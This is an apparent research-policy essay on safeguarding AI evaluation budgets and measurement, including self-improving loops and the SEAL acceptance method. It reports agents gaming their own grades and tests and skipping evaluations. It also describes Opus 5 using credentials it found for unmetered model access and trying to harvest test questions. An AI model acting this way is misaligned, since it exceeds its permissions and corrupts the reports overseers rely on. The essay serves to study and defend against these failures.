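| 2 points | 980 tasks | 1,960 tasks | 3,900 tasks |
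| 4 points | 250 tasks | 490 tasks | 980 tasks |

At 10% disagreement, the company's 200 gate tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points, even before any correction for reuse. By the same formula, if a manager quietly cuts a 1,960-task test to 490 tasks, the chance of detecting a two-point decline falls from 80% to 29%. The false-alarm rate stays at 5%, so engineers would notice only that the test finds fewer problems, which they could mistake for an improvement.

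To turn tasks into money, the company needs some assumptions. All of the values below except the first are invented, and it should replace them with its own measurements:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,960 |
| Attempts per task | 3 |
| Versions tested | 13 (12 checkpoints and the current version) |
| Cost per attempt, including grading | $2 |
| Total | 76,440 attempts, or about $153,000 |

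If tasks became eight times as long and the cost rose in proportion, the total would be about $1.2 million.

Repeating tasks is a less efficient use of the money than adding new ones. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance between tasks in the true difference between the two versions, and $\omega^2$ the variance that comes from randomness in individual attempts. With $n$ tasks and $r$ attempts per task, the variance of the measured difference is

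$$\frac{\tau^2+\omega^2/r}{n}.$$

Tripling $n$ takes the same number of attempts as tripling $r$, but it reduces both terms rather than only the second. Repeats make sense when new tasks are expensive to write or when the company wants to know how consistently the model solves each task. A cheaper plan would give the 11 intermediate checkpoints one attempt per task and the current and final versions three each. This would take 33,320 attempts and cost about $67,000.

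### Keeping the reserve out of reach

Allocating compute to evaluation in a spreadsheet doesn't reserve any machines. Computing clusters usually enforce limits with quotas, but a quota only caps what a team may use. If other teams have filled the cluster, the evaluation staff can be within their quota and still be unable to run a test. They also need a guaranteed minimum, and the training teams need a cap low enough to leave room for it.

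The guaranteed capacity must also be safe from pre-emption, in which the scheduling software stops one job to make room for a more urgent one. Pre-emption can distort a score as well as delay it, because long tasks are more likely to be interrupted. If an attempt has a 5% chance of interruption every hour, 97% of half-hour tasks finish but only 66% of eight-hour tasks do. Suppose the test has equal numbers of both, and without interruptions the model solves 80% of the short tasks and 40% of the long ones. Its true score is 60%. The evaluators will measure about 64% if they drop the interrupted attempts and about 52% if they count them as failures.

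Machines reserved for evaluation sit idle between tests, which is expensive. The company can use them for training jobs that save their progress often and stop as soon as an evaluation starts. This works only if the evaluation staff can reclaim the machines without asking the training team.

Evaluation funds need a similar barrier. If unspent funds return to the project being evaluated, its managers gain from every test they skip. If the funds expire, staff may run pointless tests to use them up. Returning them to a general pool that the project can't draw on avoids the first problem and reduces the second.

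The grader also needs a budget that the agent can't spend. Suppose the agent and the grader share $5 for a task, and the agent uses $4.90. A judge model then has ten cents to read hours of work, and it may see only the beginning or produce no verdict. The company has to decide in advance how to score a missing verdict. Counting it as a pass would reward the agent for exhausting the budget, while counting it as a failure is safer but can understate the model's ability. The staff should therefore count grading failures separately and use the reserve to rerun those tasks.

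### How RSIGym controls an agent's spending

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version of such controls. In this research environment, an AI agent tries to improve a smaller model by changing its training data, its training settings and the harness it runs in. The agent's machine has no graphics processors, and the agent has to use a single key to request training, model outputs, evaluations and extra sandboxes from remote services.

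An authorisation service outside the agent's control tracks the balance for that key. Before each call, the other services check with it that the agent has permission and money left, and afterwards they report the cost. When the balance reaches zero, the agent can't start more paid work, and the platform stops any training in progress. The platform also keeps its own itemised record, so auditors don't have to rely on the agent's account of its spending.

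One possible weakness is that the ledger records a job's cost only after the job is done. If an agent with $10 left starts five $8 jobs at once, all five could pass the budget check. Reserving each job's maximum cost before it starts would prevent this.

The agent divides a single budget, normally $500, between training and its own test runs. The platform evaluates the final submitted system once, using settings fixed in advance, and pays for this separately. The final measurement therefore has a protected budget, but the evaluations that guide the agent's choices do not. Meng and colleagues also point out that the final scores aren't held-out results, because the agent has seen the tasks during development.

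All six research agents improved the target model on average. With Claude Opus 5 as the researcher, the target model's score on a sample of SWE-bench Verified rose from 18% to 50%. But some agents tested very little. GPT-6 Sol submitted systems for two of the five benchmarks without completing any development evaluations. It finished last overall and used 6.5% of its total allowance. Other agents relied on small tests. In one run, Opus 5's model solved 9 of 30 tasks after additional training, down from 11. Even if the two versions had differed on only two tasks, both differences would favour the same version half of the time by chance alone.

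While trying to improve itself, Qwen3.8-27B compared candidate systems on six tasks. It chose one because it raised the average reward on those tasks from 0.58 to 0.75. In the final evaluation on all 37 tasks, the chosen system scored 0.563, slightly below the original's 0.567. The agent had also cancelled a full evaluation of another candidate.

The agents generally had money left, so these cases don't show that training crowded out evaluation. Each configuration also ran only once, so GPT-6 Sol's low ranking may have had other causes. But the cases do suggest that a protected reserve would need a rule requiring agents to use it. For instance, the platform could split the $500 into $350 for research and $150 for comparisons on tasks the agent has never seen, and reject any submission without such a comparison. If an attempt cost 50 cents, $150 would pay for two systems to attempt 150 tasks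 each. If the two systems got different results on 10% of the tasks, the comparison would reliably detect differences of about 7 percentage points, which is enough to confirm a large improvement but not to choose between two nearly equal candidates.

One agent, Opus 5, also found a way around its budget. Meng and colleagues billed the agent's own thinking separately, and the credentials for it were on the agent's machine. Opus 5 found them shortly after starting and sent requests to about 14 models. It checked its balance before and after each one, and the balance did not change. A monitoring agent reported this, and the researchers stopped the run after 15 successful requests, worth about six cents. The credentials gave Opus 5 unmetered access to models it had no permission to use. A budget service can control only the calls that pass through it, so a company also has to search the agent's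 environment for other credentials.

In a run without public internet access, Opus 5 tried to send an evaluation job to an address in its own sandbox that would have recorded the incoming requests. Network rules blocked the attempt. If the attempt had succeeded on a reserved test, Opus 5 could have used the evaluation service to collect the test questions.

### Pledges, rules and outside evaluators

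A whole company is harder to control than one agent, because its leaders can change the budget, the permissions and the definitions. In 2023 OpenAI announced a new Superalignment team and promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. After the team broke up in 2024, OpenAI said it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not one team. Critics replied that the announcement had clearly linked the compute to the team's research problem. Outsiders could not settle the dispute because there was no published account of what counted as safety work or how much compute each project used.

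The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it was a percentage of a fixed amount of compute. If a company's capacity doubles every six months, 20% of the original capacity is 5% of the total after one year and about 1% after two. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew at about that rate between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and describes this as a fast case.

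Anthropic has published an estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, but the estimate covers a single week and relies on best-effort labels. The company's registration statement, as Gan quotes it, describes planning compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Before an auditor could check whether Anthropic had protected its evaluation budget, the company would need to account for evaluation compute separately.

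Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter asks them to give evaluation teams enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, but leaves the amount to the developer's judgement. In the United States, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 and promised to use independent auditors. The accord sets no amount of compute for safety research, as Gan notes.

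Outside evaluators have meanwhile been negotiating more basic terms, such as what they can access and publish. Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning that Faculty's staff work inside Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the details of what embedded evaluators could access were still undecided in October 2026. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It lets evaluators it has worked with before decide on their conclusions and publication, but reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval of the full text.

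Freedom to publish doesn't help much if the developer can limit the number of runs. An evaluator who has enough compute for only 490 of the 1,960 tasks will usually miss a two-point decline, and can then truthfully publish that it found no significant change. A contract should therefore specify compute, time and the right to rerun tests, and the developer should transfer these before the evaluator sees any results.

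### Verified compute disclosures

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed a way to check how companies use their compute. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs this check, because a company can evade almost any rule by doing the prohibited work on unmonitored machines. A company could also evade safeguards this way, by running its monitors on every visible machine and leaving them off elsewhere.

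Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure:

1. The company logs every workload. Each entry gives the hours of computing time, the type of chip and the owner or account responsible. For research, it also includes the code and datasets. For model use, it gives the model, the number of tokens and, unless the user has a no-retention agreement, the transcript. Links connect an AI agent to the jobs it starts.
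2. The company converts different chips into a common unit and estimates how much capacity was idle. AI models and staff then classify each workload. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its estimated error and descriptions of, for example, 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as non-capability work.
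4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The auditor must separately check that the visible machines did what the company claims and that there are no hidden ones. The second check includes looking for research the company does on rented machines or through another developer's models.

The random sample in step 3 is a fairly strong check if reviewers can recognise a misclassified project. Because the company draws projects in proportion to their compute, mislabelled work that makes up 10% of the category's compute has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 30 projects. If it makes up 2%, the chance is 45%, although repeated disclosures would give reviewers more opportunities to find it.

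Dean and Larsen consider the basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, since companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure to cheat. This is an estimate for a proposed system, not a result from a real audit. If it means 6% of all compute, auditors could check a large reallocation, such as reducing capability research from 66% to 20%, but not a small evaluation reserve. In their example of a company's disclosure, all non-capability research adds up to 4%, so an error of 6% could be larger than the whole category.

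Optimisation pressure can also distort disclosures. Dean and Larsen warn that companies could misclassify capability research, or move work to outside machines, without anyone deliberately lying. They suggest that executives explicitly deny doing either, and that the reports eventually become part of the company's financial disclosures, where false statements carry legal penalties. Until then, companies could include them in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

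### Telling evaluation apart from capability research

A log can show that the coding company ran a model on 1,960 repair tasks, but not why. The same run could be a release test, a search for weaknesses to fix in training, or a source of successful answers to train on. Dean and Larsen group evaluations with reinforcement-learning attempts and internal coding agents in a broad category they call internal inference. They then divide this category by whether the work significantly improves capabilities.

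How a result is used is a better guide to classifying a run than the workload is. A run is part of capability research if engineers read the failures on the development tasks and change the training data, but not if it is a sealed test whose results go only into a release report. Gate tests lie in between, because they determine which version the company keeps but reveal little about how to improve it. The log records whether outputs feed into training, which helps with the clearest cases. It won't show whether an engineer read a transcript and remembered it, so the auditor should also check who opened the results.

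Strict classification could discourage evaluation. If a regulator caps capability research and counts gate tests towards the cap, each test leaves less compute for training, so the company will want to run fewer. But exempting everything called evaluation would give the company a reason to call its experiments evaluations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes principles for counting the compute used to develop a model, which are meant to limit gaming without discouraging responsible risk management. For evaluation, a reasonable compromise is to exempt only runs that use the reserved account, and to forbid releasing transcripts or scores from those runs to the training teams. A company could still use these runs to choose between versions of a model, but it would learn much less from each run.

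### Gan's model of who should give up compute

If a developer must spend more on safety, the compute has to come from somewhere. Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. In the model, a regulator wants to minimise the risk that humans permanently lose control of AI, while limiting both the services that customers lose and the delay to each new capability. The risk per month is

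$$\lambda=\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

$F$ is the level of capability, which rises from 0 to 1, and $\dot F$ is the rate at which it rises. The function $h$ gives the risk of spending time at a given level, and $k$ gives the risk of advancing, regardless of speed. $S$ is accumulated safety knowledge, and adding $\ln 2$ to it halves all later risk.

At full speed, half of the compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the process takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. More safety compute has diminishing returns, so doubling its share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

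Taking compute from customers reduces their services immediately but delays nothing. Moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety delays the end of the process by about three days. Safety knowledge then has longer to grow before each dangerous level, so this reduces risk by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers. But customers also wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free when capability research ends.

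Whether it loses less value to take compute from customers or from capability research therefore depends on how much of that compute customers could use afterwards. Gan finds that taking it from customers loses less if they could use more than 63.5% of all compute, and that below this threshold, taking it from capability research does. The calculation allows customer services to lose 11.5% of their total value over the 18 months. If that loss comes from a constant reduction in the customers' share, safety work can receive 14.8% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 58%. Concentrating the extra safety work near the beginning lowers the chance to 51%, because early knowledge protects against more of the later risk.

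Reasonable changes to the assumptions reverse this answer. Once capability research uses more than 64% of compute, taking compute from research loses less value than taking it from customers, regardless of what customers can use later. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, which favours cutting research, but that figure includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%. The threshold depends strongly on how quickly extra customer services lose value, a rate that Gan describes as chosen rather than estimated.

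One of Gan's results bears directly on classification, though I would put limited weight on the exact percentages. The paper tests how much a regulator loses by choosing fixed shares before learning how safety research works. If safety work doesn't also advance capabilities, the chosen rule is within 0.28 percentage points of the best choice an informed regulator could make among the rules tested. If it might, the loss can be many times larger. In one case, the worst-case loss is 5.9 points. Knowing whether safety work advances capabilities would remove that loss, but knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

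The model is less informative about evaluation because its regulator already knows the level of capability and how the company uses its compute, which leaves nothing for evaluation to find out. The advice to spend early doesn't apply to evaluation either, since a company has to test each new version after it exists.

### Objections to fixed shares

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring fixed minimum shares of compute for serving customers and for transparent safety research. Fixed shares are easier to audit than judgements about risk. The post accepts that a well-run system based on risk would be ideal, but warns that subjective assessments leave more room for government incompetence or malice.

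A fixed share can still be wrong for most of the period it covers. In Gan's model, a rule that gives safety 25.8% of compute at first and 5% later reduces the chance of catastrophe to 52%, compared with 58% for the best constant share paid for by customers. A company can also meet its target with work that reveals almost nothing new, such as running the same 200 tasks thousands of times. More compute also won't fix a shortage of good tasks or of people to read transcripts.

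IFP, a US policy institute, proposes moving compute to spreading the benefits of AI or to other protective work only after automated AI research crosses a specified risk threshold. This avoids slowing research that poses little danger. But the company needs a well-funded evaluation programme before the rule takes effect, so that it can detect when the threshold is crossed. Otherwise it can postpone its obligations by measuring too little.

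The amount of compute evaluation needs depends on the number of decisions and the size of the differences that matter, not on the company's total compute. The coding company could therefore fix the number of tasks and attempts required for each promotion and release, and let the percentage of compute reserved for evaluation vary. If the reserve were too small to run them, the current version would stay in place, which would give the engineers who want the new version a reason to ask for more evaluation compute.

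## Protecting measurement when a system improves itself

Guaranteed compute is of little use if the system under test can decide what counts as passing. This can happen in a *self-improving loop*, where an AI system proposes changes to itself or its successor, tests them and keeps some. People can't rewrite a full set of tests after every change, so developers often let the system maintain its tests along with its code, which gives it control over part of its own measurement.

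### One round of the loop

Suppose the coding company lets its agent rewrite its own harness, including its prompts, tools and working procedures, while the underlying neural network stays the same. In each round, the agent reads the earlier results, edits the harness, updates its tests and runs them. It keeps the new version if the score is high enough. The agent can raise that score without improving in several ways:

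| What the agent controls | How the score can rise without any improvement |
|---|---|
| Writing tests | The agent misunderstands a requirement and writes both the code and the test accordingly |
| Choosing cases | It drops long repairs that tend to time out and keeps short ones |
| Editing the grader | It counts a repair as successful if the program starts |
| Setting the threshold | It lowers the pass mark from 80% to 70% after a bad round |
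| Keeping records | It notes a failed change as a success, and later rounds build on it |

None of these requires an intention to cheat. An agent that removes slow tests to save time may also have removed the hardest ones.

The best-known loops of this kind descend from the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) uses tests instead. A coding agent edits its own code, the system scores each new version on programming tasks, and an archive keeps earlier versions so that later edits can start from any of them. A fixed routine, written by people, uses the results to select what the agent should improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends this design by letting the agent rewrite that routine too.

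In the main experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the agents could not change the tasks, the scoring or the rule for choosing which version to build on. They could read earlier results but never saw the final test tasks. On Polyglot, a benchmark of code-editing tasks, the score on the tasks that guided the search rose from 14% to 34%. On the full benchmark, most of which the agents had not seen, it rose from 8% to 27%, so nearly all of the gain carried over. Zhang and colleagues note that hiding the test tasks prevents leaks but doesn't stop agents from gaming the scores that guide the search.

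In another experiment, agents could edit the rule for choosing which version to build on. With random choice, the average test score on two other tasks was 0.428. Agents that could replace random choice with their own rules reached 0.491, and a rule written by people reached 0.532. None of these differences was statistically significant. So far, there is little evidence that a self-improving system performs much worse when people control the selection rule.

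### When a system grades its own work

Self-grading is most dangerous when the grade is also the reward. Africa and Ting (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Wireheading means manipulating the reward signal instead of doing the task.

Suppose that honest work earns an average reward of at most $r < 1$, and that the model can always give itself a grade of 1. Inflating the grade then earns at least $1-r$ more per attempt on average, so a model that maximises its reward will inflate its grades.

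Africa and Ting trained the models to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence news summaries. They ran the training for 500 rounds under three conditions. In the first, an external score determined the reward and the model didn't grade itself. In the second, the model graded itself, but the external score still determined the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

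When Llama's grades of its own summaries determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score, ROUGE, stayed near 0.05. With external rewards, the ROUGE score was about 0.20. The average self-grade exceeded the ROUGE score by 0.92 when it determined the reward and by 0.55 when it did not affect the reward. ROUGE counts the words shared with a reference summary, so even a good summary can score well below 1. This may explain part of the 0.55 gap, but not the difference between the two conditions, because both used ROUGE.

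Inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. In arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still answered about 75% of the questions correctly, so a model can learn a task while inflating its grades. The experiment covers only two small models and one very simple way to manipulate a reward.

A model can also learn to satisfy its own judge without changing any grade directly. Chen and colleagues describe a self-play experiment by Zhou in which the share of answers accepted by the model's judge rose from 72% to 94%. Accuracy on a hidden exact-match check stayed at 20% in all three runs. If both figures cover the same questions, at least 79% of the answers the judge accepted at the end were wrong. A strict panel of three judges also accepted many of these wrong answers, so adding judges would not have solved the problem.

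With robots, it is also hard to determine what physically happened. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that an automatic check of a robot's grasp can miss faults its sensors don't detect. The robot may then learn the faulty movement and repeat it on real hardware, and restoring the old software won't repair any object it has broken.

In a robotics loop by Wang, which Chen and colleagues also describe, a change had to pass replays of earlier situations, trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task. The robot still never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The program that checked whether it had reached an object accepted any position within a sphere, and the robot learned to stop on the sphere's surface. The fresh scenes and held-out task did not expose this error. People also had to repair the harness about twice for every skill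 the loop accepted, so the number of accepted skills was a poor measure of how well the system improved by itself.

### When a system writes its own tests

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao et al., 2026) studied loops in which a language model edits both a program and the tests for it. The programs played five Atari games. Each loop began with a weak program and some initial tests and ran for ten rounds. The researchers then measured each final program's game score in an evaluation hidden from the model. This evaluation could include conditions missing from the model's own tests, such as a game that sometimes repeats the previous move instead of carrying out the new one.

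Seven models each played the five games without any protection, which produced 35 final programs. All of them scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their model's own tests, but 15 did worse than random play in the hidden evaluation.

Some loops never produced a good program, and their tests were too easy to show it. Others produced one and later overwrote it, because the tests had changed along with the program and no longer checked what the earlier version did well. For example, one unprotected loop with DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a hidden score of 17.6 in the game Breakout, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its score on its own tests stayed near 1.00 throughout.

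Stricter rules for the model's tests did not solve this. One rule allowed only edits that made the tests more demanding, and another required each new program to beat a trivial one. In Breakout, both rules produced lower average scores than no protection for four of six models. A model can add many demanding tests for situations that rarely occur, and a program can beat a trivial one even after losing most of its earlier skill.

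### The limit on evidence a system produces about itself

Guo and colleagues derive a limit on how well any acceptance rule can work if it uses only evidence that the agent can see. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of rejecting a change that does no harm, and $\beta$ the chance of accepting one that makes the system worse. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the probabilities of the visible evidence in these two cases. Then

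$$\alpha+\beta\;\ge\;1-\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-),$$

where TV is again the total variation distance, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that $P_+$ and $P_-$ give to the same event.

To prove this, let $A$ be the set of evidence that leads the rule to accept a change. Then $\alpha=1-P_+(A)$ and $\beta=P_-(A)$, so their sum is $1-[P_+(A)-P_-(A)]$. The difference in brackets cannot exceed TV.

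Suppose 90% of harmless changes and 80% of harmful ones pass the agent's own tests, and the pass or fail result is the only evidence. The distance between the two pass rates is 0.1, so the two error rates must add up to at least 90%. Accepting every change that passes would reject 10% of the harmless changes and accept 80% of the harmful ones. A different threshold or a more careful review of the same results could lower one error rate by raising the other, but could not reduce their total.

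Self-produced evidence can still be useful despite the limit. If harmful changes nearly always fail the agent's tests, the distance is close to 1 and the limit allows very few errors. But if the agent's tests and program rest on the same mistake, the agent can't tell whether its tests catch harmful changes. An outside test helps only if it can detect the harm that the agent's tests miss.

### How SEAL works

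To add such evidence, Guo and colleagues designed the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. It leaves the agent's tests in place for debugging but takes away their power to approve a change. Each round works as follows:

1. The agent submits a new program and a new set of tests. SEAL rejects the submission if it fails basic validity checks.
2. SEAL runs the current program and the new one on hidden cases, several times each if necessary. These cases are separate from the agent's tests and from the final evaluation.
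3. It averages the results. Call the current program's score $b$ and the new program's score $c$.
4. It accepts the new program if
$$c\;\ge\;b-\max(\delta_{\min},\,\rho\,|b|).$$
5. If it rejects the program, it keeps the old program and the old tests.
6. It tells the agent only whether it accepted the change. The cases, the scores and the margin stay hidden.

The constants $\rho$ and $\delta_{\min}$ set how large a drop in score SEAL allows. If $\rho$ is 10% and $\delta_{\min}$ is 0.5 (both invented values), a program that scores 14 can lose up to 1.4 points, and one that scores 2 can lose up to 0.5. The minimum margin, $\delta_{\min}$, prevents small random changes from causing rejections when scores are low.

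Rolling back the tests is as important as rolling back the program. If the new tests stayed, the agent would spend the next round adapting the old program to tests it had written for the failed version.

REUSE, the promotion procedure that requires strong evidence of improvement, would reject most changes that make no measurable difference. SEAL accepts them, which lets the agent explore but leaves two weaknesses. SEAL compares each new program with the current one, not with the best so far, so small losses can add up. With a 10% margin, five successive drops of 10% would reduce a score of 14 to about 8.3. Also comparing each new program with the best earlier version would catch this. SEAL's rule also doesn't become stricter as the loop reuses the hidden cases, so a long run could gradually overfit to them.

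### What SEAL achieved

The most complete results are for Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Random play scores 1.7 and the human reference score is 30.5. The table gives the average hidden score over three runs, followed by half the difference between the best and worst run. "Own tests with rollback" means that the loop used only the agent's tests to decide whether to reject a change, and restored the earlier program and tests after a rejection.

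| Model | No protection | Own tests with rollback | SEAL | SEAL with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | Exceeded time limit | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
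| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

GPT-5.5's average doubled with SEAL, from 7.4 to 15.2. It scored 1.00 on its own tests both with and without SEAL, so an engineer who saw only that score would not have known that one set of programs was twice as good.

The evidence for any single model is weak. The averages and spreads imply that GPT-5.5's worst run with SEAL scored between about 5 and 10, and its best unprotected run between about 10 and 13, so the two groups of runs almost certainly overlap. They also overlap for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Doubao. Only Gemini's runs are certain not to overlap. The pattern across models is more convincing, because if SEAL had no effect, the chance that all six averages would be better with SEAL is about 1.6%.

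However, the loops in this comparison did not all test the same number of proposals, so some of the advantage could have come from extra search. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison with four models and equal numbers of proposals. The average score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with rollback based on the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with SEAL. Rollback achieved about 80% of SEAL's gain without any hidden test, and for DeepSeek it did slightly better than SEAL.

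Rollback alone did less well in the main experiment, averaging 9.6 across the five models that finished, compared with 9.8 for no protection and 21.6 for SEAL. GPT-5.5's result with rollback alone was 7.2 in one experiment and 19.9 in the other. With so few runs, it isn't clear how much of SEAL's benefit comes from the hidden comparison and how much from restoring earlier versions. A developer should use both, since rollback takes few resources.

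Keeping scores secret also mattered less consistently than in theory it should. Showing the agent the hidden test's numerical scores sharply lowered the average for Doubao and GPT-5.5, but lowered it only slightly for Gemini and left it unchanged for DeepSeek. Five of the six models still did better with revealed scores than with no protection. Ten rounds may be too few for most models to learn to exploit the scores, so these results don't show that revealing them would be safe in a longer run.

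In three other games, SEAL raised the average score in nine of twelve comparisons, though some of the gains were tiny. It tied in two and lowered the score slightly in one. In Pong, GPT-5.5 improved from −21, the lowest possible score, to −6, which is still a loss.

SEAL can also accept a harmful change. In one DeepSeek run, it accepted a program that raised the hidden comparison score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the final evaluation score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected the next 19 proposals. This avoided further losses, but SEAL never recovered the better program because that program had scored lower on the hidden cases.

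### Errors that graders share

A video game supplies a score automatically, but the company also wants to measure qualities such as readable code, for which it needs a human or model judge. Recall that a second judge may share a fraction $\lambda$ of the loop judge's bias, $b$. By the second proposition of Chen and colleagues,

$$\text{expected measured gain}=\text{expected true gain}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[b_{\text{final}}-b_{\text{start}}].$$

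This assumes that the second judge's remaining errors average out to zero. Suppose the agent's true quality rises from 60 to 61 while it learns to write long, confident explanations that the loop's judge rates highly. That judge's bias in the agent's favour grows from 2 points to 10.

| Measurement | Original version | Final version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 60 | 61 | 1 |
| The loop's judge | 62 | 71 | 9 |
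| Second judge, $\lambda=0.5$ | 61 | 66 | 5 |
| Grader with unrelated errors, $\lambda=0$ | 60 | 61 | 1 |

The second judge overstates the gain fivefold even if every test task is new. Averaging three judges that each share half the bias would give the same 5 points, because averaging removes only the errors the judges don't share.

The error can also accumulate. If every accepted change raises the bias by at least $\delta$, the second judge overstates the total gain by at least $\lambda\delta$ times the expected number of accepted changes. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\delta=0.4$, it overstates the total gain from 20 accepted changes by at least 4 points.

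The company can estimate $\lambda$ only with a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias. In the example, the loop's judge overstates the gain by 8 points and the second judge by 4, which gives $\lambda=0.5$. The company should use outputs produced after the optimisation, since the agent may not have exploited the shared preference at the start.

In MASS, a system that Chen and colleagues examined, the same model acted as agent, evaluator and optimiser, and one of the two external judges had also generated the practice tasks. The judges' scores improved, but results on two benchmarks with executable tests were flat. This discrepancy is a good reason to distrust the judges' scores, though it doesn't prove bias, because the executable tests may have measured different skills.

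### When the grader changes too

*Evaluator drift* is a change in scores caused by a change in the grader, not in the system. It can happen when a loop rewrites its own grading criteria or a company updates its judge model. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) distinguish drift from selection by a fixed but biased grader, which can also favour the wrong changes. They warn that if a loop revises its grader using outputs that the grader previously approved, the grader's blind spots may grow from round to round.

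The remedy is to score old and new systems with both the old and the new grader. Suppose the old system scored 70 with the old grader and the new system scores 76 with the new grader. The full comparison might be:

| | Old system | New system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 70 | 71 | 1 |
| New grader | 75 | 76 | 1 |

The new grader gives both systems 5 extra points, so the real improvement is 1 point, provided that both graders are otherwise sound. The real improvement is less clear if the new grader gives the old system only 72, because the measured improvement is then 1 point with the old grader and 4 with the new one. The new grader may detect a real advantage that the old grader missed, or it may just give higher scores to the new system's style. The company would need people or an executable check to find out which.

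The company would also need to keep the old grader and the old system's outputs. Saved outputs are enough for grading finished repairs, but if the new test gives agents different tasks, the company has to be able to run the old system again. Keeping the old grader can be difficult when an outside supplier withdraws the model behind it.

A fixed set of human-graded examples lets developers compare successive graders, but it becomes less relevant as the system changes. Suppose the company's experts graded 500 short repairs in January, and by June the agent is reorganising code across 20 files. A new grader could match the experts' grades on all 500 examples and still be unable to judge the longer work.

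The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a 2026 system by Iacob and colleagues, evolves its graders together with the agents they grade. According to Chen and colleagues, the system checks each new grader against fixed objective or human labels before using it. This keeps the graders comparable but doesn't guarantee that they judge the agents' latest work correctly. The panels that scored the final writing and proof-producing agents included the system's own evolved grader. Without that grader on the panel, the proof-producing agent no longer beat a human-engineered baseline, scoring 4.03 against the baseline's 4.08.

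Many systems have weaker safeguards. Chen and colleagues' census of 90 studies found 14 in which the system could change its grader, scoring criteria or tests. Eight of those 14 reported no fixed outside reference for the changes.

The company can use both approaches by keeping some of the January examples permanently and having experts grade a random sample of current work every month. The old examples show whether a new grader's standards have changed on familiar tasks, and the recent ones show whether it can handle new tasks. The monthly sample takes expert time, and the loop's own grader must not help choose or grade it.

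### What published experiments measure

The census figures given earlier, 60% for tests on tasks not used for selection and 22% for audits of repeated runs, are probably too high. A language model did most of the initial coding, and an independent person then coded a random sample. Among the 22 self-improvement studies in that sample, the shares were 45% and 14%. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements between the two codings and sided with the person in 174 of them.

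Only 10 of the 90 studies reported both the scores that guided the search and independent scores for the same rounds. Readers of the other 80 cannot see how the two compared as the loop progressed. Of the full set of 114 studies, 24 reported improvements that carried over only partly or not at all. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, another self-modifying coding system, accuracy on the tasks that guided its evolution rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, a gain of 42.4 points. The gains on two held-out benchmarks were useful but much smaller, at 10.0 and 13.3 points.

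Claims that a system has become better at improving itself are even harder to test. Comparing early and late rounds is not enough, because the system being improved has also changed. Progress may slow because the remaining problems are harder, even if the *improver*, the part that proposes changes, is getting better. An unchanged improver can also appear to speed up when it reaches a version of the system that is easier to improve.

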